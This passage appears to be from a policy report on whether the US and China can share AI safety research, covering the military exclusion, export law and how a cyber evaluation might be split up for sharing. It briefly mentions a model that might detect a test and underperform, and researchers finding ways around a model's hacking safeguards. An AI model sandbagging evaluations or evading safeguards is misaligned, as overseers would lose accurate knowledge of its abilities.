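Both governments included the 2024 nuclear commitment in their accounts, but the published details of the Shenzhen agreement come from Bessent. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote on 28 November that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after the summit doesn't mention the plan to exchange testing practices, and it is unclear what became of it.

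Other disputes continued. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides remained divided over AI chips and export controls. On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement on military decisions.

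The United States has justified its chip controls largely by the chips' military uses, which assumes that advanced hardware sold to Chinese civilians could strengthen China's army. Yet it also proposes to exchange testing practices with China. These positions are compatible if testing practices add much less to military power than chips do, which is plausible for general advice but doubtful for detailed cyber tests.

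China is also suspicious, and if American officials decline to share a cyber test because it could help an army, Chinese officials may see the refusal as another export control. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

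### Military-civil fusion

Many American critics doubt that any exchange with China can be purely civil. They point to military-civil fusion, a policy meant to help the armed forces use the work of civilian companies and universities, and vice versa. Xi Jinping raised it to a national strategy in 2015. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law also requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The critics argue that a promise to keep an exchange civil has no value if the army can obtain whatever a Chinese university receives.

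Procurement records give the objection some support. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, examined 343 AI-related contracts that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. It identified 273 suppliers, of which only 22 were on American export control or sanctions lists. An American institute that checked a Chinese partner against those lists would have missed most of the army's known AI suppliers.

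It may also be hard to tell who uses a civilian company's work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes MizarVision, a Chinese firm that analyses satellite images and the position signals of aircraft and ships. The firm claims on its website to have located military equipment in the Middle East before the war with Iran and to have "exposed" how American carrier groups refuel. It doesn't publicly list its clients, and its claims may be partly advertising, but armed forces would want this kind of analysis whether or not they had commissioned it.

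Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American debate often misrepresented the strategy and that China still had far to go in implementing it. China's leaders would not need a national strategy to join the military and civilian sectors if the two had never been separate. A Chinese researcher who works on biased answers or on fraud may have no contact with the military.

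Even so, an American institute can't rely on a recipient in Beijing being civilian to keep material from Chinese military officers. It has to assume that they could read anything it sends, and decide whether the material would still be worth sharing. A common definition of an AI incident clearly would be, but a set of private cyber tasks with worked solutions would not, even if the recipient is a civilian university.

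### American laboratories and the Pentagon

China could raise much the same objection about the United States. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies that build America's leading civilian models, and do much of its safety research, are therefore also defence suppliers.

Anthropic was willing to have the military as a customer but tried to exclude particular uses from this work. It sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger the security of government systems.

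The courts have reached different conclusions. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the day before the United States and China announced their AI dialogue, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

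A Chinese negotiator could use this ruling to question American promises. Suppose Chinese researchers gave an American company a technique for making AI agents more reliable, on the condition that nobody used it in autonomous weapons. If the company built the technique into its main model, it would have to impose that condition on the Pentagon, and Anthropic's experience suggests that doing so could harm the company.

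A Chinese company would still have far less chance than an American one of challenging its government. Anthropic publicly refused the US government's terms, sued, and won one of its cases. But an American company's right to sue gives a foreign partner only limited reassurance, because the military may be using the partner's research long before the case ends.

Governments also talk to gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, argued in July that dialogue lets the United States see where China is going with AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", as Chow reports. Chinese officials presumably attend for similar reasons. If so, each side will treat the other's questions as clues, and even a conversation about civil testing will have some military value.

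Fusion therefore means that neither government can rely on a civil-only exchange staying civilian, but each can still gain from giving the other something it would be content for the other's army to have.

### Nuclear weapon locks

The United States made that kind of decision in the 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the designs of its Permissive Action Links, the locks on its nuclear weapons. American officials judged that a safer Soviet arsenal would also make Americans safer.

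The United States didn't share nuclear weapon locks with China or Pakistan as it had with the Soviet Union, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing, according to RAND. One obstacle was the lack of earlier contact. American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before their governments had to decide about the locks, and RAND recommends that the United States start building similar relationships with Chinese AI specialists. Talks on a modest subject, such as how to report an accident, could be useful later even if they achieve little at first.

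There were other obstacles with Pakistan. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that the American government had decided it couldn't share the locks, partly for legal reasons. Pakistani officials suspected that American technology might contain a hidden switch for disabling their warheads. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment.

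A recipient would fear a hidden switch at least as much in AI software, which can contain millions of lines of code. A written description avoids much of this problem because the recipient can build its own version, as the Soviet Union could with the basic design of a lock. Chinese testers could read an American method for measuring how often a model hides its mistakes, then write their own program to apply it.

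Unlike most AI safety research, a lock on a nuclear weapon restrains the weapon without making it more powerful. A method for making agents follow orders more reliably might prevent an accident, but it would also make a military agent more effective. The precedent therefore best supports sharing techniques that mainly limit what a system can do, such as ways to stop an agent or require a second person's approval. Even these could encourage an army to rely more on its agents, as American officials feared the locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

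### The systems that an exclusion leaves out

The main argument against a military exclusion is that it leaves out the systems whose failure could do the most harm. A civilian chatbot may give bad advice to millions of people, but a faulty military system can bring the forces of two nuclear powers into contact, as nearly happened with the Chinese ship. Civil institutes would have little chance to study such failures if their mandates excluded military systems. The armed forces have the evidence, but they also have good reasons to keep it secret.

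Defenders of the exclusion reply that only narrow talks succeed. GCSP's article argues that governments almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. In civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, they started with limited, practical measures and expanded from there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a similar sequence to the UN Security Council in September, according to Roytburg. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally create a global alert system.

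Both proposals are narrow, but they include military subjects. Amodei's first example is biological weapons, and one of the four dangers in GCSP's article is that AI could help someone probe the systems that control nuclear weapons. They narrow the agenda by choosing a few disasters that every government wants to avoid. That is a reason to keep the agenda short, but it doesn't show that it must exclude military subjects.

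Civil aviation is a better precedent for a military exclusion. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basic treaty on international air travel, covers civil aircraft and excludes state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs and police service. Governments hostile to each other have worked under it for decades. The exclusion is not complete, however, because military and civil aircraft share the sky. When governments make rules for their state aircraft, the convention requires them to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft.

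Military and civil uses are also easier to tell apart in aviation, because an aircraft in military service is usually recognisable, while a general-purpose AI model in military service is not. A similar duty could still apply to AI. An army could promise to tell its own government's civil institute about faults it finds in commercial models, without opening its systems to inspection. The institute could then warn others without revealing how the army found the faults.

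Since 2024, the two governments have also shown that they can discuss more than civil AI. Their clearest joint commitment concerns nuclear weapons, and Bessent counted the agreement on military decisions among the main achievements of Trump's trip. They have therefore agreed on statements of principle about military subjects more readily than they have exchanged research on civil ones. Such statements carry little risk, since they reveal no secrets and neither side can easily check whether the other complies. Sharing a good cyber test would be riskier, because the recipient could use it immediately.

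A military exclusion is therefore easier to justify for test tasks, code and detailed methods than for conversations and warnings. China's army would learn nothing it could use against the United States from an American promise to keep humans in command. A warning about a runaway agent is most valuable when it reaches the officers who might otherwise mistake the agent's actions for an attack.

Lim and Kok report that George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects the dialogue to take up more sensitive subjects, such as AI weapons, once the two sides trust each other more. The history of the nuclear locks supports building trust first, but military use of AI is spreading faster than trust is growing. American forces nearly boarded the Chinese ship months before the two governments had even agreed to set up an incident channel.

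## How can an arrangement decide what to send, and to whom?

Export law applies to research as well as goods, so two safety institutes that agree to share a test can still break the law by sending it. In the United States, the main rules for dual-use technology are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. Weapons and other items designed for military use come under separate and stricter rules, so an agreement that excludes military AI mostly has to deal with the bureau.

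Emailing a file abroad counts as an export, and a conversation in an American office can count as one too. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an American institute showed controlled source code to a visiting Chinese researcher, that would legally count as exporting the code to China.

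### Published work and fundamental research

Most academic safety research needs no licence, because the regulations don't apply to published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* lists encryption code as an exception. The regulations also don't apply to research that its authors intend to publish, even if no journal accepts it. A university team can therefore discuss a new interpretability method with Chinese colleagues before the paper appears.

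The exemption covers what the research produces but not controlled material that goes into it, according to a note to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Suppose a company lends an institute the controlled source code of an unreleased model for a safety test. The institute may publish its findings, but it can't use the exemption to share the code with a foreign partner.

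According to LBNL, a national laboratory in Berkeley, California, researchers lose the exemption if they accept limits on publication, on access to the results or on the citizenship of team members. Stony Brook University quotes a similar rule, under which government-funded university research doesn't qualify if the results are protected by specific controls on access and dissemination.

Managed access is a limit of this kind. An institute that promises to give its jailbreaks only to vetted recipients can't also claim to intend to publish them. It may still not need a licence, since much of the technology that isn't on the control list can go to most countries without one, but somebody has to check the item, the destination and the recipient. American law therefore restricts a public posting, which every army can read, less than a confidential transfer to one vetted civilian.

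### Model weights in 2026

The American rules on model weights changed several times in two years. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put new controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains.

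In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and many people assumed the rule was no longer in effect. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that the controls on weights were still legally in force. Commerce formally rescinded the controls in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

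Since then, no general American rule has listed model weights as a controlled item, but Commerce can try to restrict one company's model by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

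Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos requirement. At the end of June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The letter treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The bureau had taken the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. Harvard Law Review points out that someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for the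 order "plausible" but found the facts unclear.

Withdrawing the letter didn't settle the legal question. An American institute that wants to let a British colleague query an unreleased model should therefore first get a written answer from the bureau, even though no files would leave the country.

The November rule also affects shared computing. Besides restricting overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, unless the chips are for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. Partners who wanted to build a joint testing cluster in Singapore, which helped found the network of safety institutes, would therefore first have to apply for a licence.

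### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's 2021 regulation on dual-use items also exempts technology in the public domain. Its research exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only "basic scientific research", which aims at new knowledge of fundamental principles and isn't mainly directed at a practical goal. A test of whether a commercial model can break into a network has a practical goal, so an institute would do better to rely on the public-domain exemption by publishing the work. The EU has no general deemed-export rule, although it can require a licence for technical help to a visitor when the work relates to certain weapons or military uses. Member states issue the licences, so a French institute and a Dutch one might get different answers about the same file.

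China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies has two parts, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad under any circumstances, and they need official approval to export restricted ones. In October 2026 the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. Xinhua reports that the prohibited ones would include the use of AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the restricted ones would include AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. The draft would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

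The draft exempts anything already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Exporters would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, do joint research with resources abroad or help write international standards. Using a restricted model over the internet would not count as exporting it, although Commerce took the opposite view in its June letter.

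MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement from China's commerce and science ministries, requires exporters to register listed technologies before transferring or licensing them abroad, and to state the recipient, destination and intended use. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the requirement applies until the final version takes effect.

Under the draft, a Chinese institute might need a licence to send an American partner a program that finds software flaws, and might not be allowed to send one that writes malicious code. The ministry's spokesperson mentioned attacks on the defence industry and misuse by non-state groups as dangers, but the draft's categories depend on what the technology does, so an institute can't avoid them by choosing a civilian partner.

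### Seven steps before sending a file

Partners can start by naming exactly what they want to share. "Our cyber evaluation" might mean a definition, a program, a set of tasks or a table of scores, and officials who approve sharing it may be approving all four. Even an exact list of files doesn't show what the files reveal in combination. A description of 50 tasks and a list of 50 results may each be harmless alone, but an attacker who has both can see which tasks the model does well.

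Next they can ask what the item adds to public knowledge. For example, SecureWorld's *Alert* describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came close to Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws. Anyone can download it and run it without supervision, so withholding a weaker flaw-finding tool protects very little. But a well-organized collection of public facts can save an army months of work, and an institute rarely knows what a foreign army has already worked out in secret.

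The partners should then consider who gains most from what they share. Guest and Williams suggest technical subjects that add relatively little to a model's abilities, including ways to detect hazardous behaviour and to keep AI systems safe when they interact. A method for detecting hazardous behaviour mostly helps whoever runs the most AI agents, usually companies today. The partners should also consider who gains from information about a country's abilities. Guest and Williams warn that a rival who learns that a country is strong in cyber defence may invest in better attacks or in strategies that don't rely on cyber operations. Knowing more about a country's military abilities might also make a rival bolder. These are predictions about how other governments will react, and the formal models that Guest and Williams cite give conflicting results on whether openness makes an AI race more dangerous.

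A lawyer can then check whether the item can legally be shared under the laws of the sender's country and, if the partner will send anything back, the partner's country. The answer may depend on the recipients' nationality or on promises of secrecy, so the partners may have to repeat this check after making later choices. Legal advice doesn't settle whether sharing is wise, since American law would let a university publish a powerful new jailbreak. The legal position can also change suddenly, as a letter like the one to Anthropic could make lawful access unlawful.

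It works best to choose people or teams as recipients instead of countries. The sender should also ask who else in the recipient's government could see the material. CAISI works with the NSA, for example, and China's industry ministry passes on reports of software flaws. Even an honest partner may not know everyone who could see the material, and a Chinese researcher can't promise to refuse a lawful demand from state intelligence.

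Conditions on later use can forbid recipients to use the material in weapons or military operations, train a model on it or pass it on, and can require them to report any breach. A sender might also put small, harmless differences in each partner's copy to trace a leak, but this works only if the leaked file surfaces. An army that reads the tasks, learns the technique and writes its own version leaves nothing to trace, and requiring recipients to delete the file doesn't remove what they remember.

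Finally, the partners should agree when to hold a review, perhaps after six months or when a major new model appears. By then some tasks may be too easy to be worth protecting, and the institute can publish them. A review can widen access much more easily than it can narrow it, because the sender can't recover what it has already sent. If a partner institute moves into its country's defence ministry, for example, the sender can only stop sending new material.

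### One cyber evaluation, part by part

Suppose the British institute has built a test in which an AI agent tries to get through a simulated company network. The institute wants to work on it with close allies, the whole network of institutes and a university in Beijing. A single rule for sharing the whole test would be either too strict for its definitions or too loose for its worked attacks.

| Part | What it contains | Where it can go |
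|---|---|---|
| Risk definitions | What level of ability counts as dangerous | Public |
| Test protocol | Time limits, number of attempts and scoring rules | Public, apart from instructions that draw out a model's attack skills |
| Software | The general program that runs the model and records its actions | Public |
| Tasks | The simulated networks and their weaknesses | Managed access for older tasks; current ones stay at home |
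| Solutions | An expert's working attack on each network | Stay at home |
| Scores | The overall pass rate and the results for each step | Overall rate public; step-by-step results under managed access |
| Safeguards | What stops the model helping attackers, and known ways around it | General design public; ways around it go to the developer first, then to vetted testers |

The definitions might class a model as dangerous if, in at least half of its attempts, it takes over the whole simulated network without human help. Britain loses nothing by publishing this definition, and the Beijing university can then apply the same standard to Chinese models. The two sides might still disagree about what counts as human help, but they could discuss that openly.

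Software is hard to classify because the tools an agent needs can be more sensitive than the program that runs it. The program that starts the model and saves a transcript is general, and similar programs are already public. A module that scans a network for weak points and plans the next move is much closer to an attack tool. The institute can publish the general program and withhold the module along with the tasks.

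The British institute keeps its current tasks to itself even though it trusts its allies, because every extra copy makes the tasks more likely to end up as training data. Vetted partners can use older tasks to check that their equipment works and that they score results the same way. Partners have less need for the solutions. A scoring program only has to check whether the agent reached a certain file, so a partner can run a task without knowing how an expert would solve it.

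An overall pass rate helps bank managers and ministers decide how much to worry. Step-by-step results also show where the model gets stuck. If it usually fails when moving from an office computer to the main server, an attacker who sees this learns that one skilled person at that step could make the whole attack work. Although both are just numbers, the step-by-step results are therefore more sensitive than the overall pass rate.

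Ways around the safeguards go to the developer first, as with any jailbreak. The general design can be public, because outsiders learn little from knowing that a second model checks requests for signs of an attack.

The Beijing university would receive only the public parts. It could build its own tasks using the same protocol, run them with the same general software and report a pass rate. A military exclusion based on the subject of the research would exclude none of the seven parts, since they all count as civil.

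### Comparing scores without exchanging tasks

Suppose each side tests its own country's best model on 100 private tasks, all equally hard, and reports only the pass rate. The British model passes 62 and the Chinese model 65. Before anyone announces a Chinese lead, the institutes need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

If a model has a probability p of passing each of n tasks, the variance of its pass rate, a measure of how far the rate varies by chance, is p(1 − p)/n. When two results are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of a chance error in the gap:

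standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

The true probabilities are unknown, so the institutes use the observed rates. This gives a standard error of √[(0.62 × 0.38)/100 + (0.65 × 0.35)/100], which is about 0.068, or 7 percentage points. By the usual convention, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That would be at least 13 or 14 points here, and the observed gap is 3 points.

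So the results don't differ detectably, but they don't show that the models are equally good either. They are consistent with anything from a British lead of about 10 points to a Chinese lead of about 16. To detect a gap of 3 points, each institute would need roughly 2,000 tasks, far more than most could write and keep secret.

The formula assumes that the results are independent, meaning that for a model of a given ability, passing one task doesn't change its chance of passing another. Real tasks often violate this assumption because they share a trick. If an institute's 100 tasks were 20 groups of five near-copies, the model might pass or fail each group as a whole. Each side would then have only 20 independent results, and the standard error would rise to about 15 points.

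Comparing the models also requires the two sets to be equally hard, because a 62 on difficult tasks may reflect more skill than a 65 on easy ones. The institutes could check this by running both sets on the same open model. If it passed 80 of the British tasks and 50 of the Chinese ones, the sets would clearly differ in difficulty. But with only 100 tasks in each set, the check has a standard error of about 7 points and would miss a modest difference.

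Secrecy therefore makes the comparison less precise. If both models were tested on the same 100 tasks, the institutes could compare results task by task, which would cancel out much of the variation due to task difficulty. The private method can detect a large gap, such as one country's model passing 30% of the tasks and the other's passing 70%. It can't establish which model does better when their pass rates are close, and it relies on both institutes reporting honestly.

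### How ready are the proposals for conditional sharing?

**Shared protocols** are the most developed option. The network of safety institutes finished a joint guide to testing in 2026, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers in China have signed voluntary safety commitments too. Bucknall and colleagues also propose standards for protecting model weights that would let companies keep their actual security measures secret. A shared protocol can fail without anyone noticing, because two institutes may use the same words while one tries much harder than the other to bring out a model's abilities. Politics can also distort a protocol's content. Bucknall and colleagues say that trade rules favouring international standards have given Chinese actors a pretext to impose standards that suit them on foreign companies in China, though they consider such misuse the exception.

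**Verification research** is at an earlier stage. Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for checking how computer chips are used were nascent. Formal methods prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, and they considered these "severely underdeveloped" for language models and autonomous agents. Rivals can study verification methods together without sharing attack tasks, and joint development would make both sides more likely to trust the result. A working verification device could still fail if its owner tampered with it or used chips inspectors didn't know about. Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup.

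Another proposal is **testing at the owner's site**, where a visitor brings the test and the owner keeps the model. A Cold War precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control talks. AI developers already let government testers examine unreleased models, but only under agreements with institutes they trust, and the United States and China have no such arrangement.

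The visitor has to trust the owner in several ways. The owner could supply a weaker model than the one it uses, or the model might detect the test and underperform. The owner's computers could also record the visitor's tasks, in which case the owner would have them after all. Using tasks the visitor is willing to reveal, or running the test on an isolated machine that both sides inspect, would reduce this risk. Export law still applies, since a foreign tester who sees controlled source code on the owner's screen may have received a deemed export.

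**Cryptographic proofs** could replace some of this trust. In the simplest version, which is ready now, an institute publishes a short digital fingerprint of its tasks before a test. Changing even one character of the tasks would change the fingerprint, so a partner that later sees the tasks can check that nobody swapped in easier ones. A zero-knowledge proof can also show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. An institute could in principle use one to prove that a particular model passed 62 of its 100 tasks while keeping both the model and the tasks secret.

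This more ambitious version is hard to use at full scale. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang produced a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That was a large advance, but the proof covered a single run, and an agent attacking a simulated network may call a much larger model thousands of times. Even a valid proof can't show that the tasks were difficult, that the testers tried hard, or that the model they used is the one the army has.

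**Licences that forbid military use** are easy to write, and some AI developers already use them. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military uses, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could do little about a model that anyone could download. Within days it announced an exception to the ban for American defence agencies and their contractors.

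A licence has more effect when the material isn't public and the recipient has something to lose. The British institute could make its partners promise not to use the older tasks for military work, and could stop supplying new ones if a partner broke the promise. A breach would still be hard to discover, and a court in the recipient's country might not enforce the promise against that country's armed forces. Licences also have to define "military use", and a contractor that tests software for both banks and the navy could disagree in good faith with the sender about what the term covers.
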